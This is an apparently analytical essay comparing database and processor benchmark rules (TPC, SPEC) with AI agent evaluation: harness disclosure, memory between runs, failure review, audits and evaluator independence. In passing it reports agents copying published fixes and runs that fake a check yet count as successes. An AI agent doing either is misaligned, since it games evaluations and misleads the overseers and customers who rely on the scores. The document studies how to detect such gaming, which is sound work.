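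Both sides are partly right. Choosing the best of several models is ordinary product development, and whatever part of the chosen model's advantage is real will last, while any part due to luck will fade as people vote on the released model, provided that the new votes come to outnumber the old ones. A fixed set of tasks has no such correction, because the developer usually publishes the same score it used to choose the variant. The developer could avoid this by choosing the variant on one set of tasks and reporting a fresh run on another.

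Developers also learn what voters like from private testing, and new votes from similar voters won't correct for that. ARC Prize addresses this problem in its policy by telling developers that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback.

### Memory between runs

SPEC's median works only if the three runs are separate measurements. Some processors and operating systems monitor a program as it runs and adapt to it, which SPEC considers useful and allows even in base results. But such a system could carry over those adaptations from one run to the next and finish faster each time. In the extreme case SPEC describes, it would recognise the program and its input, skip the calculation and print the answer.

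Under SPEC's rules, a system may not carry over any information that identifies a specific program, whether stored on purpose or merely left in memory, but it may adapt to the general workload. For instance, if it detects that today's programs need large blocks of memory, it may prepare more of them, even though later programs in the suite will then run faster than the first few.

Agents with a memory raise the same question. Suppose an agent saves notes after each repair. SPEC's standard would allow a note reminding the agent to run a program's existing checks before finishing, but not one recording where the calendar program stores its date rules, because that could help with every other fault in that program and with the same fault in the next run. The simplest rule is to erase the notes and start each attempt from a fresh copy. Since memory helps customers who keep an agent on one program,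 a developer could reasonably publish a second score with memory switched on.

### Internet access and failed runs

SPEC's programs don't need the web, but the agents in Cursor's audit copied published fixes from it. A base result for agents should therefore come from a closed network, and any result from an open network should be labelled as such. ARC Prize leaves web search off because an agent that searched for help could reveal the hidden tasks to outsiders.

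A rule for failed runs is harder to write. SPEC requires every run to produce valid answers, so a failure ends the test. Agent benchmarks are meant to count failures, but some failures are not the agent's fault. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites and desktop programs. In 10.7% of them, the grader had rejected acceptable work. In another 4.7%, the task was broken; for example, one task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

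A developer therefore has good reason to review failures, but the review can only raise the score if it leaves out the successes. In the example with 500 tasks, an average run has 200 failures. At the rates Dong and colleagues found, about 21 would become successes and 9 would drop out as broken. The score would rise from 60% to 321 ÷ 491, or 65.4%. Each of those corrections might be right, yet the result would still contain every faulty repair that the grader had wrongly passed. (Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their figures say nothing about how many there would be.)

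Successes and failures should get the same review, and a task that one agent's developer excludes as broken should be excluded for all agents. Reruns after a crash need a similar limit, because if an agent's own command filled the disk and stopped the test, a rerun would give it a second attempt. When ARC Prize can't complete a test at a particular setting because the developer's online service keeps failing, its policy is to leave out that result and explain why.

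### ARC-AGI-3 with two agent harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to discover each game's rules and goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with ARC Prize's standard agent harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the model's low scores on the harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and had the system summarise long records, which it calls compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as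 much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and argued that tests should use them too.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to all of a developer's customers. He acknowledged that parity between developers could be a problem, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported settings and costs.

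ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its standard harness is the same for all models and lets each model choose which notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the developer's own methods for managing a long record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores and costs for the September model at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
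|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. The model scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are each the best of six settings, and ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. In the standard harness, the differences between settings are too large and regular to be mostly luck, apart from the odd result at "low". In the adapter, the 1.3-point difference between "high" and "max" may be chance.

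A change of harness can also change which model appears to lead. In ARC Prize's official results for July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI then reported 38.3% for Sol in a different harness, which put it ahead of Opus 5, as The Decoder noted. But the two models had also played different games. Opus 5 was tested on ARC Prize's hidden games, while OpenAI's figure came from the public ones, where Sol scored 13.3% even in the standard harness.

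By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming the harness. It also listed GPT-6 at 99.95%, which is close to that model's best adapter score and far from its best standard score, so the other scores near 100% probably come from adapters too.

ARC Prize defends the standard score on the grounds that it compares models under equal conditions, and believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapted score is a better guide for customers, who will use the model with its usual memory. It also avoids penalising a model for losing something its developer trained it to rely on. But part of an adapted score is due to the developer's software, and ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves.

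The standard and adapted scores don't quite correspond to SPEC's base and peak. SPEC lets each vendor choose its own compiler for base, as long as the vendor treats all programs in the suite alike. An adapter that handles every game the same way and is open to all customers would therefore count as base. ARC Prize's standard harness is stricter, as if SPEC made all vendors use one compiler.

The equivalent of peak would be a harness built for a particular game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test of such a harness with Duke University. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in the game its hand-made harness was designed for and 0% in an unfamiliar one. A customer with a different game would learn nothing useful from the 97.1%.

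The costs in the table also show that budgets are hard to enforce. An agent allowed to use more time or money can make more attempts at a problem, which is why the changed time limits on Terminal-Bench mattered. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, yet all twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost more. Enforcing the cap would not necessarily have favoured weaker settings, because the most successful setting in the standard harness was also the cheapest. Publishing the cost beside each score, as ARC Prize did, at least lets readers compare agents on both.

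ARC Prize labelled the two harnesses clearly, but others sometimes quoted the score without the label. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% in its opening without naming the harness. News reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that the site's own coverage had made this comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

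SPEC requires anyone who publishes estimated scores to mark each number with "est." or "estimated" right beside it, which helps keep the label with the number. A footnote is not enough, but in a graph the word may appear in the title or legend if readers can plainly see it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* comes close by treating scores as self-reported unless it notes otherwise, but a notice at the top of a page is lost when somebody copies a number. Under a rule like SPEC's, OpenAI would have had to write "99.9% (Provider Adapter)" in its announcement.

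## Full disclosure reports and what agent developers publish

A label such as "99.9% (Provider Adapter)" identifies the harness behind a score, but readers still don't know the prompts, the time limits or how many runs the developer threw away. Those details belong in a separate document, such as the full disclosure report that the TPC has required with every database result since its first benchmark in 1989.

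### One database result in 47 pages

A recent example is the *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2026) from South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA). It covers Sunjesoft's Goldilocks database on a Taejin T&S server. Both companies helped build the test.

The benchmark, TPC-C, simulates a wholesaler whose staff enter orders, record payments and check stock. Its score, tpmC, is the number of new orders the system processes per minute while also doing the other work. TTA lists four facts together at the front: 101,552 tpmC, a total cost of 264,485,000 won, a price of 2,605 won per tpmC, and "Available Now".

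Readers can recompute the score. TTA lists 42,653,886 new orders and the times when measurement began and ended, which are 25,201 seconds apart. That makes 101,552.8 orders per minute, which matches the published figure once the fraction is dropped. TTA also gives the average time that its 80,000 simulated users spent typing, thinking and waiting. At those averages, each user should finish a transaction about every 21.2 seconds. Since 45% of transactions were new orders, the system should receive about 101,700 new orders per minute. The close match suggests that the simulated users did pause between entries, unlike in the batch tests of the 1980s.

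The report answers most of the questions that Caniano wanted buyers to ask vendors in 1988. He worried that vendors had shrunk the database to fit in memory. TTA states that Goldilocks is designed to keep its data in memory, and lists the number of rows in every table, including 240 million customers and about 2.4 billion order lines. Caniano also asked about the duplicate log. TTA's testers pulled out one of the log disks while the system was under full load, and the system kept running. In another test, they cut the power to the database server, restarted it, compared the orders in the database with those it had confirmed to users, and found none missing.

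TTA publishes a graph of response times for each type of transaction, because an average can hide rare long waits. Nine in ten new orders took no more than 0.103 seconds, and the slowest took 0.486. (Both figures include 0.1 seconds for a simulated screen.) In Fujitsu's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2008), the average new order took 0.835 seconds, but at least one took 20.8 seconds.

A database can also look fast for a few minutes if it puts off saving changes to disk. TTA let the system run for 65 minutes before measuring, then measured for seven hours. Its report graphs orders per minute over the whole period and lists the checkpoints, during which the database saves its accumulated changes. Checkpoints started about every 28 minutes and took about 11 minutes each.

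The appendices list the database and operating system settings and the transaction source files, which TTA supplies separately. Fujitsu printed its source code in its report, which is one reason the report runs to more than 300 pages. TTA also includes a letter from Doug Johnson, a certified TPC auditor, who lists what he verified and gives his opinion that the result complied with the rules.

### Why the price and date stand beside the speed

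Shanley recalls that before the TPC required a full price, vendors often quoted only part of the tested system's cost. *Price and the TPC* (Huppler, 2010), a presentation by the council's chairman at the time, compares a truck with a small car. Both seat two people, and the truck wins any towing test, but a buyer who needs only the two seats would waste money on it. In a computer, the expensive part may be fast memory or specially selected processors that a buyer can't see in the score.

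The TPC therefore requires anyone who quotes a tpmC figure to also quote the price per tpmC and the date when customers can get the system. The date matters because some vendors reported results for systems that were not on sale, according to Computer Business Review. The TPC's rules let vendors publish results before a system was available if they committed to a date. In 2010, Huppler wanted to shorten the permitted wait from 185 days to 90.

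Some vendors also manipulated the price of the tested system by building special, very cheap terminals. Shanley admitted to Computer Business Review that producing the cheapest terminal had become a game. The TPC responded by excluding terminals from the price. It also requires the price to be what any customer would pay for the same configuration.

TTA's reported price depends heavily on that rule. The two servers had a list price of 1,095 million won, and the seller took off 930.6 million, or 85%. Without any discounts, the whole system would have cost 5.6 times as much per tpmC. The discount is legitimate if other customers can get a similar one, which a sceptical customer can check by asking for a quote.

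Huppler conceded that price is harder to verify than speed, because it depends on marketing. The TPC's price also leaves out electricity, staff and downtime. He said that by 2010 few customers would have bought the systems vendors configured for these tests, so it was hard to confirm that anybody had paid the published price.

For agents, the cost of a score can be as informative as the score. Suppose one agent solves 62 of the 100 invented repairs for $310 and another solves 65 for $3,900. The first costs $5 per solved task and the second $60, so a company with thousands of small faults to repair would probably choose the first. The developer should calculate this cost at the rates customers pay, since running its own model may cost it much less. The TPC's pricing rules already cover computing that customers rent by the month or pay for as they use it, so developers could also publish prices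 for agents sold as online services.

### What a rival could find

Shanley recalls that rival vendors began to complain about one another's results as soon as they published them. They had plenty to examine in the full disclosure reports.

Fujitsu, for instance, had to describe any difference between the system it tested and the system it priced. Of the 99 client computers in the test, 98 were not the model it priced, and some of those had much slower processors. Nine of the ten storage units were also a different model. These differences don't show that the score was wrong, and the substitutes may well have reduced the system's performance, but disclosing them let rivals see exactly what to question.

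The auditor's letter in TTA's report calls the server "TR2210 H6" in one place and "TNS2210 H6" in another. This smaller discrepancy is probably a typing error, but a competitor could ask about it.

Rivals could not find results that a vendor had chosen not to publish. Shanley told Computer Business Review that vendors were selective and that nobody had worked out how to make them publish unflattering figures. Fujitsu notes that its version of TPC-C no longer required a repeat run to show that results were reproducible. The omission matters little when a score rests on tens of millions of orders, but it would matter much more for an agent tested on 500 tasks, whose score can easily move by two points between runs.

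### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe spending an afternoon trying to decide which of two published SWE-bench Verified scores to cite. The scores were for what seemed to be the same model but differed by about ten points. The testers had used different agent harnesses, and the maintainers of the official harness had since changed its version label, so even the documents and code together did not settle the question.

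The researchers then listed five fields that a reader would need: the benchmark and grader version, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each field and averaged the scores for the fields that applied. Eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while four that introduced older, non-agent benchmarks, such as the exam-style MMLU, averaged 0.66.

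None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models in a form the researchers accepted, and none fully identified the software environment in which the agents worked. To identify it, the researchers wanted a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. Some papers gave only a version label, which the maintainers could later attach to different software.

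The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20. It reported 2,294 tasks and one attempt per task for each model, but it gave no version number for the tasks or the grader and no count of failures by type. AgentBench scored highest of the eight, at 0.70, partly because it sorted outcomes into five types and counted them.

These averages are rough. One person scored all the papers, once, and scored two of them from their abstracts and code repositories because the full text would not load properly. The standard for cost also seems to have varied. MBPP, one of the older benchmarks, got full marks for reporting the compute used in training, while SWE-bench got nothing for similar information. If MBPP had also got nothing, the average for the older benchmarks would fall to 0.59, still well above 0.38.

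The agent papers averaged 0.44 on the harness field, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not apply to the older benchmarks. Leaving that field out would lower the agent papers' overall average to 0.36, so it raised the average, contrary to what Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. The gap between the agent papers and the older benchmarks comes from the other fields, especially cost and the description of the benchmark.

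The audit also covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not developers' reports on their own products. Developers may do better on some fields. Moghadasi and Ghaderi have the impression that companies tend to report cost while academics tend to leave it out.

### A disclosure form for agents

The researchers found omissions but no false statements, so they recommend that harnesses record the details automatically. They supply short patches that make two open-source harnesses write a file at the end of each run. The table compares that file's contents with TTA's report.

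| Item | TTA's database report | Moghadasi and Ghaderi's file for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model or product version | Database edition and a parts list for the servers | Model name and date of the run |
| Agent harness | Settings of the software around the database | Harness version, tools, step limit, hash of the environment |
| Prompts | Source code of the transactions | Hash of the system prompt |
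| Attempts | One seven-hour measurement | Number of attempts per task |
| Cost | Itemised price over three years | Tokens (pieces of text) processed, tool calls, time and dollars |
| Excluded runs | No list of trial runs | Number of tasks included, but no list of discarded runs |
| Trajectories | Totals and distributions | Number of failures of each type |
| Grader | Description of the checks, with an auditor's letter | Grader version |
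| Uncertainty | None given | None given |

The form's most serious gap for agent scores is that a developer could run the benchmark ten times, publish the best score and still fill in every field truthfully. A version for agents should therefore list all complete runs with the final configuration, give the reason for discarding any of them, and state the margin of error.

A full disclosure report should also include trajectories where possible. Dong and colleagues could show that graders had wrongly rejected acceptable work only because the benchmarks had released each agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. In one case, the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed five posts recommending a single book. Anthropic's own trajectories would show whether its published scores for Opus 4.8 included copied fixes, which Cursor's separate tests could not show.

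Reading trajectories takes judgment, however. The two models that Dong and colleagues used as reviewers disagreed on 74 of the 150 failures, either about whether the failure was real or about its cause, and people had to decide. Another five cases couldn't be resolved from the released evidence. Details are also easily lost. The study's records list one reviewer as a Claude Sonnet model without giving the version.

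Some of this information is already public for prominent scores. When ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, it disclosed more about cost than any of the eight agent papers did.

### Objections to full disclosure

TPC-C's transactions have been public since 1992, but a database still has to process them, no matter how well its makers know them. An agent, by contrast, can repeat a solution it has already seen. Publishing trajectories increases this risk because a successful trajectory contains the solution. Dong and colleagues warn that even unpublished logs can leak if a company reuses them in training.

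This is a good reason to withhold tasks and trajectories while a benchmark is in use, but not to withhold the harness version, the number of attempts or the cost. The benchmark's operator could publish a hash of the hidden tasks on the day of the test and release the tasks when it retires the benchmark. Anyone could then recompute the hash to check that nobody had changed the tasks. But because of the delay, outsiders would learn about a faulty grader only after buyers had relied on its scores.

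Some tests measure whether an agent can do harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network. A trajectory from a successful attempt might serve as instructions for a criminal, so the developer should not publish it. The developer could still publish the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools and how often the model refused. Those details would help readers interpret a low score without teaching them the attack.

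Companies can also object that trajectories reveal trade secrets. A rival could copy the prompts and tools that make a harness effective, or train its own model on the recorded reasoning. The TPC's practice partly answers this objection. Vendors disclose the settings that a customer could change and the code they wrote for the test, but the TPC has never required them to publish the database product's own source code. Fujitsu even kept the program that simulated users private and published only that program's input scripts.

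By the same standard, an agent developer could keep its model's weights and training data secret but would have to disclose any prompt or setting it had written for the benchmark. It is harder to decide what must be disclosed when the prompt is part of the product. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash of the prompt instead of its full text, which would at least let a developer prove later which prompt it had used. But nobody can tell from a hash whether the prompt contained hints about the tasks.

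Online services raise a different problem, because once a company replaces or withdraws a model, even a complete report describes a system that nobody else can test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of the run so that readers can compare it with the company's list of changes, but they acknowledge that they can't make a company publish one.

Cloud databases show that a full disclosure report is at least possible for a service. Alibaba Cloud's *TPC Benchmark Full Disclosure Report* (2025) covers a cloud database with 2,340 data nodes that scored about 2.06 billion tpmC. TPC (2025) lists the database's version number, the date it became available and an expiry date for the result, three years after publication. An agent's score could also expire, either after a much shorter period or when the developer changed the model or harness, whichever came first. The old report would still be a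 useful record of the test, but the developer could no longer present it as a forecast of what customers would get.

### What an auditor could see in confidence

Most of these objections are to publishing the material, so the developer could still show it to an auditor bound to secrecy. The public report would then have to state what the auditor saw. The material could be divided between the public report and the auditor as follows.

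| Material | Public report | Auditor in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks | Number, type and a hash | Full tasks, answers and grader |
| Prompts and harness | Version, tools, limits and a hash of private prompts | Full prompts and harness code |
| Trajectories | Counts by outcome, and examples that are safe to release | Every trajectory, including successes |
| Discarded runs | Number and reasons | Complete logs and scores |
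| Training data | Whether the developer searched it for the tasks | The search method and the matches |

The auditor should get the logs of successful runs as well as failed ones, because runs that copied a fix or faked a check can be counted as successes. The auditor also needs to get the logs directly from the system that ran the tests. A developer that prepared a separate set for the audit could leave out the runs it wanted to hide.

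The number of discarded runs is the detail developers have the least reason to keep secret. Publishing it would not reveal any task, dangerous method or private prompt, so a developer that shows it only to an auditor should have to explain why.

If a model has changed since it was tested, an auditor with confidential access could confirm from the logs what the old version did, but could repeat the test only if the developer had kept that version running. A developer that wanted to keep citing the score could agree to preserve the model and harness until the result expired, even if customers could no longer use them.

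## Independent audit and who can carry it out

When an auditor reads logs that the public can't see, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. That is an improvement only if the auditor knows what to look for, has no stake in the score and is free to report an unwelcome result. The TPC went four years without requiring auditors before it began to certify them in 1993.

### Why the TPC moved the check forward

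Before 1993, a vendor published its score with a full disclosure report, and rivals who found a fault could challenge the result. If the TPC upheld a serious challenge, it removed the result from its official list. By then, as Shanley points out, the score had already hurt the vendor's competitors and the TPC's credibility.

The dispute over Oracle's discrete transactions made this delay harder to defend, because the press reported it widely and the doubts spread to the TPC itself. Vendors were spending hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, on TPC tests, and that money would be wasted if nobody believed the results. In September and December 1993, the council voted to create a group of certified auditors who would have to approve every result before the vendor could submit it to the TPC or publicise it.

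Auditors can only check a test against the rules, so they alone would not have prevented the Oracle dispute. They also needed the ban on benchmark specials, which the council passed that same September, to object to a feature like Oracle's.

### Independence and the auditor's checklist

Clause 9 of the TPC-C specification sets out who may audit a result. The auditing firm may gain nothing from the outcome except its audit fees. It must not have sold performance advice for the benchmark it is auditing, since it would then be reviewing its own work. It also may not have financial ties to the vendor that sponsors the test or to any supplier of the tested components. The rule on suppliers matters because a good score for a computer also advertises the database that runs on it. The TPC must also have reviewed the auditor's qualifications.

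Under the clause, the vendor can still pay the auditor's fee and hire a different auditor next time. An auditor who wants repeat business therefore has some reason to be lenient, but approving a bad result also risks the auditor's reputation with the TPC.

The auditor works through a checklist of several dozen items. Some concern the size of the database and whether it survives failures, which vendors had neglected in the 1980s. Others concern the simulated users. About one new order in a hundred must contain an item number that doesn't exist, so that the system has to undo the order. The auditor checks that the share is between 0.9% and 1.1%, and that the vendor's program is written to anticipate such orders only in permitted ways, which gives a little protection against software designed to exploit the test.

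The auditor can also check the vendor's account against the database left after the test. About 1% of order lines should call for goods from another warehouse, and an order has ten lines on average. If the lines are independent, about 9.6% of orders (1 − 0.99^10) should contain at least one such line, and the auditor can search the database to check this. The growth in each table's row count must also be consistent with the number of transactions the vendor reports.

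An auditor of agents could use the same approach. Rerunning the grader on the files each agent left behind would reveal some altered or mistaken scores. The auditor could also compare the number of reported attempts with usage records from the online service that ran the model. If a developer reported one run of 500 tasks but the records showed enough traffic for ten runs, the developer would have to explain the difference.

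The public sees only the auditor's letter, because Clause 9 does not require a detailed report. A vendor can reuse an audit for a new result if the auditor confirms that the hardware and software products are the same, that the new disclosure report matches the old one, and that the price complies with the rules. This saves money when two companies sell the same system. To reuse an audit of an AI agent, the auditor would need proof that the developer had not changed the model while keeping its name.

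### The evidence that audits worked

Shanley calls the auditing system "very effective", but he was a TPC officer writing the organization's history and had an interest in saying so. He does not say how many results auditors rejected or compare the number of successful challenges before and after 1993. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because the ban on benchmark specials came at almost the same time.

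His counts of published results give a little evidence about the burden. TPC-A peaked around July 1994, about half a year after the council's second vote on auditors, when 33 companies were publishing TPC results and 115 systems had TPC-A scores. Compulsory audits therefore did not immediately drive vendors away. Vendors published about 300 TPC-A results and 130 TPC-B results in all. By January 1998 there were 143 official results for TPC-C and 28 for TPC-D, which was newer and more expensive to run.

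None of this measures accuracy. A vendor might publish because the audit made its score more believable, or because customers demanded a TPC score whether or not it was believable. The auditors probably caught real errors, since the checklist covers several of the shortcuts vendors had taken in the 1980s, but it is not known how many.

### Review by competitors at SPEC

SPEC has a committee, rather than auditors, review results from its processor suites before they appear on its website. The committee is drawn largely from companies that sell competing products.

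Testers may publish elsewhere without this review as long as they follow the rules. In that case, any SPEC member may ask for the raw file, which includes the full configuration of the tested system. The tester must make the file available to interested members within 10 working days, and its contents become public. SPEC gives the example of a company that announces a score of 1,000. A rival learns from the raw file that the system used 50 chips, and can then advertise its own machine, which scored 999 with 25 chips.

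This works partly because SPEC supplies the test programs and the tools that build, run and check them, so a suspicious rival can often buy the machine and repeat the test. For TPC benchmarks, each vendor writes its own programs from the TPC's description of the work, so there is more to verify and repeating a test costs far more.

Competitors can still overlook a problem that isn't visible in the files, as they did with Intel's compiler optimisation. An independent auditor with the same files might have missed it too, but one with access to the compiler's source code would have had a better chance of finding it.

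Peer review of agent evaluations would work best with released models and public benchmarks, because the developer of an unreleased agent would be reluctant to show rivals the agent's trajectories.

### Futuremark withdraws a word

A tester that doesn't compete with the companies it tests can still depend on them. On 23 May 2003, Futuremark, which made no graphics cards, accused Nvidia of cheating in the 3DMark03 benchmark. Eleven days later, the two companies issued a joint press release in which Futuremark called Nvidia's driver design "an application specific optimisation and not a cheat".

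Futuremark said it now understood Nvidia's strategy better. Graphics chips work best in different ways, so a chip's maker might reasonably want to replace a general shader with one that suits its chip. That could justify some of the replaced shaders, but not the clipping planes, which depended on the camera's fixed path.

The Register suspected in *FutureMark* that lawyers for both companies had won concessions. It also thought, citing comments by the benchmark's producer, that Futuremark had already tacitly admitted it could not risk antagonising a company like Nvidia. Nvidia had left Futuremark's beta programme earlier that year, and the press release raised the prospect of its return. The Register's account is a journalist's interpretation and does not prove that pressure caused the retraction, but Futuremark clearly had something to gain from better relations with Nvidia.

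The retraction did not change the measurements. A reviewer with an affected card and both builds of the test could still see the score fall, whatever Futuremark called the cause. If a safety evaluator whose evidence consists of confidential logs softens its conclusion, outsiders have nothing to check the new conclusion against.

### Who checks agents in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, are publicly funded, so they don't need fees from developers, but they do need access to the models. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let the two institutes (CAISI then had another name) test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, and the institutes published joint reports on the tests in late 2024. A government tester with no legal right to see a model can lose its access by being too critical, much as Futuremark could lose a partner.

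METR is a nonprofit that measures what agents can do and what risks they pose. It relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally.

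OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception, among other things, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

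Apollo has collaborated with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. It has also published its own papers on deceptive behaviour in leading models, so its work with developers has not kept it from reporting unwelcome findings. Clause 9 bars an auditor that has sold performance advice for the benchmark under audit. Whether research like the OpenAI collaboration comes close to selling such advice would depend on who paid for it and whether Apollo later judged the same models with the same tests.

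ARC Prize, which relies on donations, is in a stronger position with models already on sale, because it can run them on its hidden tasks itself. It still needs a developer's help to test an unreleased model.

MLCommons is an industry consortium that depends on its members for funding. In its MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware, the companies that submit results review one another's submissions, much as they do at SPEC. In December 2024, MLCommons also launched AILuminate, which uses a partly hidden set of prompts to grade how chatbots answer dangerous requests. AILuminate is only a partial model for auditing agents, because a single answer is much easier to check than an agent's work over hundreds of steps.

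### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI publishes much of its work openly, including the comparison on staff tasks in which OpenAI's newest model did worse than Anthropic's. Epoch's relationship with OpenAI caused a dispute over an earlier benchmark.

FrontierMath is a collection of original and very hard mathematics problems that Epoch introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch disclosed this only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back, and had agreed orally not to train on them. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner, and accepted that it should have pressed harder for openness.

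In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that customers could use and got about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, the two tests used different selections of problems, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing time, so the lower score is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. But customers learned from Epoch's test what they could expect from the product, which they had not learned from OpenAI's announcement.

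Clause 9 would not have ruled out OpenAI's payment as long as the fee didn't depend on the score. The bigger problem was that one competitor had seen the answers and the public didn't know. The TPC didn't need a rule about this because every vendor could read the transactions in its benchmarks. An auditor of an agent benchmark with hidden tasks should find out which developers have seen them, and the published result should list those developers.

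### How independent the evaluators are

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and compares METR to an accountant, who would normally count as conflicted after living with or dating the people under audit. It argues that METR would have to withdraw if the same standard applied.

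Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those supervisors. METR also lacks the power of a certified TPC auditor, whose approval a vendor needs before publishing an official result. METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic's conclusions, which is valuable to readers, but Anthropic can release the model anyway.

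More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter in September 2026 that is meant to answer some of these objections. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to let evaluators work inside their companies on certain terms. The table compares these terms with Clause 9.

| Issue | TPC's Clause 9 | AI Evaluator Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|
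| Pay | Nothing beyond fees for the audit | No payment or reward that depends on the findings |
| Ownership | No financial tie to the sponsor or its suppliers | No ownership or control by a leading AI company |
| Other business | No paid performance advice on the same benchmark | No other significant business with such a company |
| Competence | The TPC certifies the auditor | Relevant expertise, with no certifying body named |
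| Access | Whatever the checklist requires | The same as senior staff who do similar risk assessments |
| Publication | A letter with the auditor's opinion | Methods, findings and evidence, after limited redaction |
| Retaliation | No provision | Protection from lawsuits and from loss of funding |

The letter's requirements are stricter than Clause 9's on nearly every point except competence. They need to be, because a TPC auditor follows a fixed checklist, while an evaluator of AI risks must often decide what to test. Companies that want a favourable finding therefore have more to gain by influencing the evaluator's work. Accenture may have trouble meeting the letter's condition on other business, since it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

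The signatories cite the AEF-1 standard as an example of suitable terms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also go easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back.

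He illustrates this with an invented co-founder of an AI company who gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Clause 9 might not cover this either, because it mainly concerns what the auditing firm gains, rather than what its employees gain. Barring evaluators from taking a job with the company for a year or two after an assessment would help. A rule can't stop evaluators from wanting to be invited back, but a developer could weaken that motive by promising several years of access in advance.

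### Auditors by December 31

Many developers will soon have to choose auditors. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies would first review risks themselves, then bring in outside auditors and evaluators, whose reports their boards would consider independently (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

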